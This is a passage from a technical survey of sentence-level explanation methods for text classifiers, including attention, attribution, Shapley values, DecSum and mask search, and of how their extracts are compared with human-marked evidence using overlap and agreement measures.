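Mixing is more extensive when a single transformer reads a whole document. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023) studied this with the Longformer, a transformer that handles long texts by computing only some of the attention weights. The film reviews in the study averaged 686 words, and people had marked about 8% of the words as evidence. The models learned only from the reviews' labels and then had to find the marked words.

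| Model | F1 for labels | F1 for words, positive reviews | F1 for words, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Longformer, last layer's attention | 94.4 / 94.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Longformer with a ranked attention layer | 92.6 / 93.9 | 14.1 | 19.6 |
| RoBERTa applied to each sentence, same added layer | 91.9 / 90.8 | 25.5 | 27.3 |

The Longformer was the best classifier, but its own attention was no better than chance at finding the evidence people had chosen. An added layer gives every word a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes a fixed share of the highest scores towards the review's label and the rest towards zero, so that a few words stand out. Applying RoBERTa to one sentence at a time with the same layer improved the results further.

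Even the better method uses attention, though in a form designed for picking out evidence, and it classifies slightly less well. People had not marked most of the words it picked. Bujel and colleagues state that they measured only plausibility. The Longformer may have relied on words that people wouldn't mark, in which case its attention could be faithful and still score at chance level.

### Attention over separate sentences

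Researchers responded to the criticism partly by trying to repair attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts, including concentrating the weights on fewer words and accounting for the size of the vectors they multiply. It also cites a 2020 paper by Bastings and Filippova, who questioned the need to make attention faithful when other methods already measure the influence of the input.

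The method is still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, December 2025) presents a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case. The classifier converts each sentence into a vector separately, then computes attention weights for each law by comparing the sentences with that law's text. It uses these weights to average the sentence vectors and passes the averages to its final layers. The explanation for a law consists of the sentence with the highest weight in each attention head. One sentence extracted for the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights was about officers who repeatedly mentioned the applicant's Roma origin.

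This design avoids two of ExHiT's weaknesses. ExHiT gives a review the same sentence ranking whatever the label, while here each law gets its own ranking. The sentence vectors here also contain no information from other sentences, so a high weight at least refers to the sentence shown. The 2019 experiments found attention most informative under roughly these conditions.

Pawar and colleagues agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that attention can provide an explanation, though not the only one. They tested their extracts by removing the top sentences and checking how the predictions changed, and concluded that attention was useful. The test is easier to interpret here than in ExHiT because removing a sentence rescales the other weights but doesn't change the other sentence vectors. It is still needed because the network transforms the averages before classifying the document, so a sentence with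 twice the attention doesn't necessarily have twice the effect.

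## Choosing sentences to explain an existing classifier

SCC, ExHiT and MIL-BERT score sentences or passages by design. A hospital or an advertising firm may instead have a classifier that reads the whole document and returns only a label, and may be unable or unwilling to retrain it. The methods below choose which sentences to show without changing the classifier, by running it on altered versions of the document or examining its gradients.

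### Adding up word scores

The easiest approach uses word-attribution software to score every word, then adds up the scores within each sentence and shows the sentences with the highest totals. Integrated gradients and LIME are two of the best-known methods for scoring words.

Integrated gradients, which Cadigan and colleagues applied to the words of MIL-BERT's passages, moves in small steps from a neutral input b, in which a placeholder replaces every word, to the real text x. If f is the classifier's score and ∂f/∂xᵢ is its gradient for the vector of word i, the word's attribution is

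φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x)

with the products summed over the numbers in the vector. The attributions of all the words add up to f(x) − f(b), so a sentence's total is its share of the score. Zafar and colleagues point out that summing by sentence makes sense only for methods with this property.

LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes how it generates many variants of a text by deleting words, gives more weight to variants close to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. Each word's coefficient is its attribution. Because the variants are random, two runs on the same document can give different explanations. The sum of the coefficients in a sentence estimates how the classifier's output would change if the whole sentence were deleted. But random word deletion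 rarely removes a complete sentence and leaves the rest intact, so LIME has hardly any data on which to base this estimate.

Summing also favours long sentences. Suppose the four words of "The acting is superb" have attributions of 0.01, 0.04, 0.00 and 0.25, for a total of 0.30. A 40-word sentence about the plot, with 0.01 for each word, totals 0.40 and ranks higher, although no word in it stands out. Length affects the ranking even when the attributions are pure noise around zero. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of words, so long sentences tend to rank near the top or the bottom. A 36-word sentence, for example, will tend to have a total three times as far from zero as a four-word one.

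*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores, instead of summing them. In the example, averaging ranks the sentence about the acting first, by 0.075 to 0.01. But averaging favors short sentences, so the one-word sentence "Superb." would outscore almost any longer sentence containing the same word. The averages also no longer add up to the classifier's score. Neither summing nor averaging handles "The plot is dreadful but the acting is superb" well, because strong attributions of opposite sign cancel out.

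### Removing one sentence at a time

A more direct test is to delete a sentence, run the classifier again and see how far the score falls. This takes n + 1 runs for a document with n sentences. It works well when each sentence contributes independently to the score, but it can fail completely when two sentences contain the same information.

An invented review has three sentences: (A) "The film is a waste of time." (B) "Don't waste an evening on it." (C) "The sound is a little muddy."

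| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
| B and C (A deleted) | 0.95 |
| A and C (B deleted) | 0.95 |
| A and B (C deleted) | 0.90 |
| C only | 0.35 |
| Nothing | 0.30 |

Sentences A and B each score zero because removing either one leaves the other to produce the label. C scores 0.05, so a one-sentence extract would consist of C and present the muddy sound as the reason for the negative label.

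Something similar happens when the classifier is very confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studied language models that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. One of them gave a probability of 0.987 that a patient with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech" needed immediate care. Deleting any single word lowered this by at most 0.008. The five words whose deletion lowered it most included "droop" but also "glasses", from a remark that the patient wore them for reading. Deleting whole sentences would have helped with this note, since both symptoms are in the same sentence, but it would not help if a second sentence described the stroke again.

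Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for redundancy between sentences. The Shapley value of a sentence is the average change in the score when it is added, taken over every possible order of building up the review one sentence at a time. A raises the probability by 0.60 if it is added before B and by nothing if it is added after, so its value is 0.30. B also gets 0.30 and C gets 0.05, and the three values add up to the full rise from 0.30 to 0.95.

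Delaunay tested how much difference this makes by planting rules with known effects. For example, the instructions might tell the model to label a note "immediate" if it contained either of two code words. When the model followed the rule, the code words made up 64% of the top-ranked words under single-word deletion, 74% under LIME and 97% to 99% under two versions of Shapley values. With only one code word, every method reached at least 95%. For the model Delaunay examined most closely, single-word deletion agreed best with the planted symptoms and the words people had highlighted in a set of medical notes and sentence pairs. But it was also less faithful there than the methods that delete words in combination, so its closer agreement with people would have been a poor reason to choose it.

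Shapley values have a blind spot too. If A and B had an effect only when both were present, each would still get 0.30, but a reader would need to see both, whereas in the original example either would do. Writing v for the classifier's score on a given set of sentences, one can tell the cases apart with

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing)

This value is −0.60 for the redundant pair and would be +0.60 for a pair that works only together. In Delaunay's tests with code words, its sign correctly distinguished the two cases at least 98% of the time. An extract could use the sign to label pairs as "either of these" or "these two together", which a plain list of sentences doesn't show.

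### Scoring whole sentences directly

Shapley values take a lot of computation because there are so many combinations to consider, though far fewer for sentences than for words. SHAP, the standard software, samples these combinations and estimates the values by weighted regression. Zafar and colleagues compared two ways of getting sentence scores from it. The indirect way sums SHAP's word scores, and the direct way deletes whole sentences instead of words.

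They explained each text ten times with the same classifier and compared the top quarter of the ranking across runs. With direct scoring, the typical overlap was higher for sentences than for words by 62 to 67 percentage points on film reviews, 25 to 65 on medical abstracts and 12 to 36 on Wikipedia articles, depending on which of four classifiers was used. With indirect scoring, sentences often varied more than words, so the gain seems to come from having fewer units to sample. SHAP was allowed at least 2,048 subsets per text, enough to cover every possible subset when a text has at most eleven sentences, which leaves hardly any randomness for texts that short.

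Another of their tests kept the trained classifier's encoder, which turns the text into vectors, and gave the other layers random weights. This should change an explanation that reflects what the classifier learned. On the film reviews, the top quarter of sentences changed entirely in 49% of cases, compared with only 8% for the top quarter of words. Sentences are again more likely to change entirely by chance, because two pairs drawn at random from eight sentences share no sentence more than half the time. When Zafar and colleagues used integrated gradients instead of SHAP, sentences did worse than words on this test.

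Sentence scores can be too coarse even when they are repeatable. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs SHAP on words, sentences, paragraphs or segments that the user marks by hand. In its worked example, a language model is asked whether to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Sentence scores identified the two relevant sentences but did not show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. After the user split off phrases such as "signature and only dish", a fidelity score based on deleting and inserting segments in order of importance rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This is a single example, chosen to show the tool's strengths. In a small comparison, four machine-learning experts preferred the hand-segmented explanations to two automatic kinds in 64% of judgements.

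*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a related trade-off with explanations made of longer spans of text. Removing the spans lowered the classifier's confidence less than removing other kinds of explanation did, because the spans included words with no direct effect on the prediction. But keeping only the spans preserved the prediction better, perhaps because they were coherent pieces of language. Whole sentences probably behave similarly. However, Rychener and colleagues found that a simple sentence-based method matched the classifier better than word-based LIME and SHAP, so the extra words don't always make an explanation less accurate.

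### Searching for a mask, or for the best of several methods

Scoring sentences one at a time can produce a poor extract, because the top three may all repeat one point. Some methods therefore score the extract as a whole.

MaRC, the method in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the word stays, at 0 an uninformative padding token replaces it, and in between the classifier receives a blend of the two vectors. Starting from some initial mask, MaRC follows the classifier's gradients to values that minimise

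−S(kept text) + S(removed text) + size penalty + smoothness penalty

where S is the classifier's score for the label, usually the logarithm of its probability. The first term rewards sufficiency: the kept text alone should produce the label. The second rewards comprehensiveness, since the removed text should not produce it. In the three-sentence review, the first term and the size penalty would be content with either A or B. The second term pushes MaRC to keep both, because whichever it left out would still produce a negative label. The smoothness penalty encourages neighbouring words to have similar values, so MaRC tends to select continuous passages, although they need not begin or end with a sentence.

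*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* applies a similar objective to the sentences of a prompt. It trains one network to choose sentences, using a second network as a stand-in for the language model. After training, the first network can explain an answer without querying the language model again. This is fast, but the quality of the explanation is limited by how well the second network approximates the language model.

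ISR, short for instance-specific rationale extraction, leaves the scoring to existing methods and chooses among them. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, argue that no scoring method is best for every document and that the right length of an extract varies too. For each document, ISR collects the candidates proposed by attention, integrated gradients, LIME and several others, at different lengths, both as scattered words and as continuous passages. It deletes each candidate in turn and keeps the one whose removal changes the classifier's probabilities the most:

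δ = Δ(output for the full text, output without the candidate)

where Δ is a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. ISR can recover from a bad ranking by one method, provided that another method has proposed something better. If none of them puts A and B in the same candidate, ISR will never test deleting them together.

Both methods need some adjustment for long documents. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* made ISR return several continuous passages of at least five tokens each. It also made MaRC explain the classifier's prediction instead of the correct label. The correct label isn't available when a classifier is in use, and evidence for it doesn't explain a wrong prediction. The paper found that its extracts from court cases differed substantially from legal experts' reasons.

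### DecSum

Hsu and Tan's method, DecSum, selects a few sentences to represent the whole document. Their model f is a Longformer that predicts a restaurant's later rating from its first ten reviews, and it outputs a number of stars, not a class. DecSum chooses the extract X̃ from the full set of sentences X to keep three losses small.

1. **Same prediction.** L_F = log |f(X̃) − f(X)|. The model should predict the same rating from the extract as from all ten reviews.
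2. **Same spread.** L_R = log W(Ŷ_X̃, Ŷ_X). Here Ŷ_X contains the model's prediction for each sentence of the reviews on its own, and Ŷ_X̃ the same for the extract. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which the predictions in one set would have to move to match the other set.
3. **Little repetition.** L_D = Σ max cos(s(x), s(x′)), summed over the sentences x in the extract. Each sentence's vector s(x) represents its meaning, and the maximum finds the most similar other sentence x′ in the extract.

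The total loss is αL_F + βL_R + γL_D, and the standard version sets all three weights to 1. The second loss matters because quite different restaurants can have the same predicted rating. If half the sentences about a restaurant suggest one star and half suggest five, a few lukewarm sentences might reproduce the overall prediction but hide the disagreement. The second loss favors DecSum summaries that include both one-star and five-star sentences.

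Trying every possible extract would take too long, so DecSum adds one sentence at a time. It chooses the first sentence by the spread loss alone, because a single sentence that happened to match the overall prediction could trap the search. It then uses beam search, extending each of the four best partial extracts with every remaining sentence and keeping the best four results. Finding 15 sentences for each of the 3,623 test restaurants took three days, or over a minute per restaurant. Without the first loss it took less than an hour, presumably because the Longformer no longer had to read every candidate extract.

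Hsu and Tan cut all extracts to about 50 tokens for the comparison. The first column of figures gives the mean squared difference between the model's prediction from the extract and its prediction from the full text. The other columns show how often the model, and then people, picked the restaurant that later had the higher rating in 200 pairs.

| Text shown | Difference from full-text prediction | Model correct | People correct |
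|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reviews | 0 | 85.5% | – |
| DecSum | 0.0005 | 85.5% | 54.7% |
| PreSumm (general summariser) | 0.339 | 66.0% | 49.7% |
| Random sentences | 0.356 | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| Integrated gradients, summed by sentence | 0.436 | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The typical difference is about 0.02 stars for DecSum and 0.6 stars for the general summariser. But DecSum searches for the match that this column measures, while the other methods select sentences without using the target. A hundred sentences contain almost four million sets of four, and some will reproduce nearly any prediction by coincidence. The poor result for integrated gradients is also weaker evidence against it than it looks. The method tended to select strongly positive or negative sentences and skip neutral ones, which can distort the summary's prediction even if the selected sentences influenced the original prediction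 most.

Hsu and Tan don't claim that the model used the sentences DecSum selects. One of their checks suggests how much the match can depend on quirks of the model, such as sensitivity to sentence order. DecSum normally puts the selected sentences back in the order they had in the reviews. When Hsu and Tan left them in the order of selection, the model's accuracy on the 200 pairs fell from 85.5% to 75.0%.

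### What people could do with the extracts

The 200 pairs came from a trial on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The two restaurants in each pair were in the same city and had the same average rating after ten reviews, but their averages differed by at least one star after 50. Participants saw an extract for each restaurant and guessed which would do better. Hsu and Tan collected three guesses per pair for each kind of extract.

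Only DecSum's extracts led to accuracy significantly better than chance (54.7%, p = 0.017). However, the test did not compare the methods with each other, and with 600 guesses per method, DecSum's lead of four percentage points over random sentences could easily be luck. Participants' opinions did not reliably show which method helped most either, since 16 of those who saw the integrated-gradients extracts strongly agreed that they had helped in deciding, compared with 12 for DecSum.

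The model did as well with DecSum's extracts as with the full reviews, but people given the same extracts barely beat chance. This may be partly because the task is hard for people whatever they read. Hsu and Tan couldn't measure this because participants in pilot studies found the full text of ten reviews overwhelming, so the main trial left it out. The extracts can also be puzzling. For a sandwich shop in Scottsdale, DecSum selected "Freaky fast!" along with a complaint about staff who mocked a customer as he walked away. The model's rating based on this extract was close to its original one, but a reader can't tell how much weight it gave each sentence.

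## Collecting human summaries and measuring overlap with them

Researchers often test an extract by comparing it with the sentences people choose from the same document. This measures only plausibility, because the annotators don't know what the classifier relied on. The result also depends on the annotators' instructions and the overlap formula, sometimes enough to change which explanation method scores highest.

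### What annotators see and what they mark

Researchers usually give annotators the correct label and ask for the evidence behind it, according to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023). An annotator who is told that a review is negative will look for support for that label, and may find it in a review they would have called mixed. The annotators in that paper instead chose the label themselves and then marked the evidence for it. The paper dropped neutral texts from its sentiment data because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for neutrality. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), three annotators read a claim and five pieces of evidence, then marked the important words before choosing a label. They marked three items again weeks later to check their own consistency, but three items are too few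 to measure it reliably.

People mark much more evidence when they are asked to mark all of it. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets with evidence marked by people, including a well-known set of film reviews. The original annotators marked 7% to 9% of the text of those reviews. New annotators, who were asked to mark all the evidence, marked 19% of the text in a sample of 50 reviews. They marked more passages per review (about 12 instead of 8), and their passages were longer. An extract that quotes one of the additional passages would count as wrong under the original markings but right under the new ones.

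Marking all the evidence in a document takes a long time. Medical professionals needed 31 minutes on average for one report of a clinical trial, and only one of them read each report, so DeYoung and colleagues could not measure agreement on these reports. Choosing a fixed number of sentences is quicker and makes summaries easy to compare. But an annotator who must choose three has to leave out a good fourth sentence from some reviews and include a weak third one from others.

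The wording of the instructions matters too. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave Mechanical Turk workers 100 short texts from film reviews, with the correct labels, and varied the instructions. Three workers marked each text. Chiang and Lee then compared the markings with the words that several attribution methods ranked highest. The last two columns show the agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

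| Instruction | Words marked | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence in the label | 21% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mark the parts that support the sentiment (the examples show long phrases) | 45% | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients is the better method under the first instruction and the worse one under the other two, even though the classifier and its explanations did not change. Workers also agreed with each other most under the first instruction. Giving them examples changed how much they marked but did not make them agree more.

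Chiang and Lee hand-picked the workers for this comparison after open recruitment gave poor results. When they admitted anyone with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the submissions for one task contained no marked words, although the instructions said such submissions would be rejected. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this to 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or apparently random ones.

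When several annotators mark the same document, researchers usually merge their choices into one reference. The reference can contain everything that anyone marked (the union), only what everyone marked (the intersection), or something in between. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who provided evidence marked it. A word therefore needs two votes when there are three such annotators but only one when there are two, so in the second case the majority rule produces the union.

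*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compared the union of the human evidence with its intersection on HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social-media posts that three people each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Models that learned from this evidence mostly did better with the union. This is a reason to train on the union, but not necessarily to score extracts against it, since a longer reference is easier to match by chance.

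### Measures of overlap and agreement

Suppose a review has 15 sentences. A person picks sentences 2, 5 and 9 as the most important, and a classifier ranks 2, 9 and 12 highest.

Precision at matched length is the share of the classifier's top k sentences that the person also chose, where k is the number of sentences the person chose. If each side has three sentences and two are shared, precision is 2/3, or 0.67. Intersection over union (IoU, also known as Jaccard similarity) is the number of shared sentences divided by the number of distinct sentences chosen by either side, which in this example is 2/4, or 0.50.

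Token F1 is more suitable when the two selections differ in length. If P is the share of the model's tokens that the person marked and R is the share of the person's tokens that the model selected, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Whole-sentence extracts score lower when people marked the evidence as short phrases, even if the extracts contain all of it. If a person marks five words and the model extracts the whole 20-word sentence around them, precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.40.

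DeYoung and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts a passage from the model as a match if its IoU with a human passage is above 0.5. They then compute F1 from the matches. Token F1 and passage F1 can rank models differently. On film reviews, a select-then-predict model that learned only from labels had a token F1 of 0.322 and a passage F1 of 0.012, presumably because it picked scattered words. When the same design also learned from human evidence, its token F1 fell to 0.285 and its passage F1 rose to 0.124.

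Attribution methods score every token, so computing F1 requires choosing how many tokens to keep. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids this choice by summarising precision and recall at every possible cut-off in one number, which is high if the tokens that people marked are near the top of the ranking. For a random ranking, AUPRC is roughly the share of tokens that people marked. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, random rankings scored 0.014 on clinical trial reports, where people had marked about 1.4% of the text, and 0.186 on a reading task where they had marked about 18%. An AUPRC of 0.2 would therefore be far above chance on the first dataset but barely above it on the second.

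ROUGE, a family of measures from summarisation research, compares the wording of two summaries instead of their positions in the document. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order. The recall version of ROUGE-1 is the share of words in the human summary that also occur in the model's summary. It gives partial credit for a sentence that nearly repeats the one a person chose, but it also gives "The acting is dreadful" a score of 3/4 against "The acting is superb". Schlegel and colleagues warn that scores of this kind can be unreasonably high when the wording is similar but the meaning differs, and unreasonably low in the opposite case.

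None of these measures corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two sets of choices:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the invented review, the person and the classifier both chose two sentences and both passed over eleven, so pₒ = 13/15 = 0.867. Each chose a fifth of the sentences, so pₑ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and κ = 0.187/0.32 = 0.58. The raw agreement of 87% looks much better because most of it consists of sentences that neither side wanted.

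Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators and copes with missing answers:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here the share of pairs of judgements about the same sentence that differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the judgements were paired at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the invented review it is 0.60, slightly above kappa because the two formulas estimate chance a little differently. By convention, researchers often discard data with an alpha below 0.667 and treat values above 0.8 as ideal. Bacco and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold suits a task as subjective as choosing the most important sentences.

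A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing who was compared with whom. DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for film reviews, but they compared each annotator with a reference made from the majority vote of both annotators. Each annotator had marked nearly all the words in that reference (recall was 0.989), so it seems to have contained only words that both had marked. In the invented review, suppose a second person chose sentences 2, 9 and 12. The kappa between the two people is still 0.58, but the kappa between either person and the sentences they both chose (2 and 9) is 0.76. Annotators will nearly always seem to agree more when they are compared with a reference that includes their own votes.

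### Four annotators and 150 film reviews

Bacco and colleagues used precision at matched length to compare their two classifiers, SCC and ExHiT. SCC ranks sentences by their individual sentiment scores, while ExHiT ranks them by attention. The sample was 150 randomly drawn IMDB reviews that both models classified correctly, 100 from the test set and 50 from the training set, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The study therefore doesn't cover extracts from misclassified reviews.

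Four annotators each picked the three most important sentences in a review of at most 15 sentences. They could see whether the review was positive or negative. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.47 for the training reviews and 0.61 for the test reviews. In a 15-sentence review, this means two annotators typically shared about two of their three choices on the test reviews and slightly fewer on the training reviews.

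Bacco and colleagues merged the annotators' choices in three ways, keeping the sentences that at least one, at least two or at least three annotators had picked. If the merged summary of review j has Nⱼ sentences and TPⱼ of them are among the model's top Nⱼ, the review scores TPⱼ/Nⱼ. The overall score is the average over all reviews whose merged summary has at least one sentence.

They also altered ExHiT to see what affected the agreement. Some versions included the mask for empty filler sentences, the positions of the sentences, or both. In another, they kept the first transformer's original weights fixed during training, hoping that the second would have to do more to find important sentences. The table shows the results for the test reviews. Its ExHiT versions join the sentence vectors end to end.

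| Model | Accuracy | Picked by at least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExHiT | 92.59% | 53.82% | 49.15% | 46.63% |
| ExHiT with mask | 92.51% | 67.24% | 59.82% | 54.88% |
| ExHiT with positions | 92.37% | 64.34% | 58.13% | 52.19% |
| ExHiT with both | 92.67% | 70.27% | 63.65% | 55.56% |
| ExHiT, first transformer fixed | 89.50% | 63.43% | 52.78% | 44.11% |
| SCC | 93.51% | 70.74% | 65.22% | 55.22% |

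When the reference was the sentences picked by at least two people, the mask and the positions together raised ExHiT's agreement with it by 14.5 percentage points, but accuracy by only 0.08 points, or 20 of the 25,000 test reviews. Fixing the first transformer lowered accuracy by about three points but raised agreement by nearly four. Accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether a classifier's extracts will resemble people's choices. A developer choosing between the versions of ExHiT by accuracy alone could easily have picked the one with the least plausible extracts.

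### What a random ranking would score

Neither of the papers by Bacco and colleagues gives the score of a random ranking, but it is easy to derive. If people chose N of a review's m sentences, each sentence in a random ranking has a probability of N/m of being one of them. The expected precision of the top N sentences is therefore also N/m.

Three sentences chosen at random from a 15-sentence review would have an expected overlap of 20% with the human summary, or 30% if the review had only ten sentences. A full average would weight each review by its own N and m. All the models in the table are clearly better than chance, but their scores are less impressive than they look because chance overlap is well above zero.

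When two selections have the same length, kappa can be computed directly from the precision p:

κ = (p − N/m) / (1 − N/m)

Correcting for a chance level of 20% turns SCC's 65.22% into 0.57, the basic ExHiT's 49.15% into 0.36, and the improved ExHiT's 63.65% into 0.55. These values are approximate because the merged summaries varied in length and many reviews have fewer than 15 sentences. They also aren't directly comparable with the annotators' alpha of 0.61, which measures how well individuals agree with one another rather than with a merged summary.

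Requiring fewer votes for a sentence to enter the human summary makes the summary longer, which raises the score expected by chance. Four annotators with three picks each cast 12 votes per review. Given an alpha of 0.61, those votes must have covered about four to six different sentences on average in 15-sentence reviews. A random ranking would then score roughly 26% to 39% against all the sentences that anyone picked. SCC's score rises from 65.22% to 70.74% when one vote is enough instead of two. If the summaries grew from three sentences to five, the chance-corrected score would stay at about 0.56, and the gain would come entirely from the longer summaries.

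### How large is SCC's lead?

SCC clearly beats the basic ExHiT on the test reviews. Bacco and colleagues suggest that this is partly because SCC's task is closer to that of the annotators, who also judged the sentiment of individual sentences.

SCC's lead over the improved ExHiT is only 1.57 points, or about five sentences out of some 300. When people chose three sentences in a review, one more correct sentence adds a third of a point to the average over 100 reviews. The improved ExHiT was slightly ahead when at least three annotators had to agree. It was also ahead on the 50 training reviews, with 63.50% against SCC's 57.83% for sentences that at least two people had picked. Over all 150 reviews, the improved ExHiT scored about 63.6% and SCC about 62.8%.

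The training reviews complicate the comparison. They are less typical of ordinary use, since both models had already learned from them, and the annotators agreed less about them. But ExHiT had a small advantage, because Bacco and colleagues chose the layer for its ranking by agreement with people. The safest reading is that the two models are about equally good at picking the sentences people pick, once ExHiT has its mask and positions.

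### Different sentences with the same message

In one negative review, at least three of the four annotators picked sentences 1, 3 and 4, while SCC picked 5, 6 and 9, so its precision is zero. But Bacco and colleagues read the review and found that both sets of sentences were negative. A reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so more than once, and any measure based on sentence positions counts as mistakes the complaints that annotators didn't choose.

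They therefore devised a second score that needs no human summary. Annotators read the three sentences in each model's extract and judged whether each one suggested a positive or a negative review or was neutral. They didn't see the model's prediction, and Bacco and colleagues shuffled the sentences from all reviews together so that the annotators couldn't use the context. With the predicted label c as +1 or −1 and the judgement s as +1, −1 or 0, the score is

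1 − ½ × (average of |c − s|)

A sentence that matches the label gets one point, a neutral sentence gets half a point, and a sentence that contradicts the label gets none. An extract with only neutral sentences therefore scores 50%.

| Model (test reviews) | Second score | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ExHiT | 78.33% | 26.00% |
| ExHiT with mask and positions | 86.50% | 13.00% |
| SCC | 92.67% | 11.56% |

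Calculated from the two columns, the share of sentences that contradict the label is about 9% for the basic ExHiT, 7% for the improved version and under 2% for SCC. So the improvement to ExHiT mainly replaced neutral sentences with ones that matched the label, and did little to reduce the share that contradicted it.

The second score corrects an obvious unfairness, but it strongly favours a model like SCC. SCC ranks sentences by how likely they are to be positive or negative, and the annotators then check whether the sentences are positive or negative. Any decent sentence classifier would do well, even if it played no part in classifying the document. For example, one could label reviews by their length, print the three most negative sentences next to every "negative" label, and score close to 100%.

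The score also doesn't measure importance. "The sound is a little muddy" scores as much as "This is the worst film I have ever seen", and three versions of the same complaint score as much as three different ones. ExHiT loses half a point for "You'll be glad you did", even if the sentence did count against the film in context.

A random baseline would help here too. Most opinions in a strongly negative review are negative, so three randomly chosen sentences would probably score above 50%, but the exact figure is unknown.

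Bacco and colleagues conclude that precision is enough, since the two scores seem to rank the models alike and the second requires new annotations for every model. The evidence that the scores are interchangeable is weak, however, because only three models were compared and their rankings don't always match. They match on the test reviews, with sentences that at least two people had picked. On the training reviews, SCC beats the improved ExHiT on the second score, 88.67% to 82.67%, but has lower precision for all three ways of merging.

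### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

Merging annotators' summaries in any way hides how much the annotators disagreed, and several papers from 2026 examine what is lost. Most of this work is about hate speech, where people disagree about the label as well as the evidence.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at HateXplain posts where some annotators chose "hate speech", the others chose "offensive" and nobody chose "normal". These made up 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set. Annotators who chose different labels for such a post had marked much the same words, with an average IoU of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for annotators who chose the same label. The difference was not statistically significant. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels. A model can therefore match the human evidence perfectly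 and still predict a different label from the majority.

Conversely, *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which models individual annotators' explanations, reports that people who agree on a label may explain it differently. The finding comes from a few annotators and a small test set, without significance tests.

One response is to train a classifier on the proportions of votes, such as two-thirds "hate speech" and one-third "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues found that this barely changed accuracy on the disputed posts described above (60.5%, compared with 59.5% for training on majority labels), but it reduced the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers on those posts from 0.71 to 0.65. Accuracy is a poor test of this approach because it treats the majority's label as the right answer. With three annotators per post, though, a lone vote could be either a considered minority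 view or a mistake.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, did the same for the evidence. They used HateXplain and a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts had annotated. The experts agreed on the evidence more than HateXplain's annotators did (alpha 0.62 against 0.49). One method in the paper trains a classifier to predict the label and, at the same time, to match its attention to the words people marked.

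The human evidence came in several forms. The majority form includes a word if most annotators marked it, and the union form includes it if at least one did. The soft form gives each word a value based on how many annotators marked it, so a word marked by one of three annotators still has some weight. The two soft versions below were also trained on soft labels, and differ in the formula that measures the distance between the model's output and people's choices.

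| Human evidence used in training | English token F1 | English AUPRC | Portuguese token F1 | Portuguese AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Soft, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Soft, cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

For this method, a soft version of the evidence agrees best with people in English, but the majority version agrees best in Portuguese, perhaps because there was less useful disagreement among the experts. These results are more mixed than Muscato and colleagues' conclusion that softer forms of evidence generally do better. The choice of formula made a bigger difference than the choice between majority and soft evidence.

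Small gaps in the table may also be noise, since each model was trained with a single random seed. Another reason for caution is that, on the English data, a version trained on randomly sampled words had the highest passage-overlap score, at 0.557 compared with 0.539 for majority evidence.

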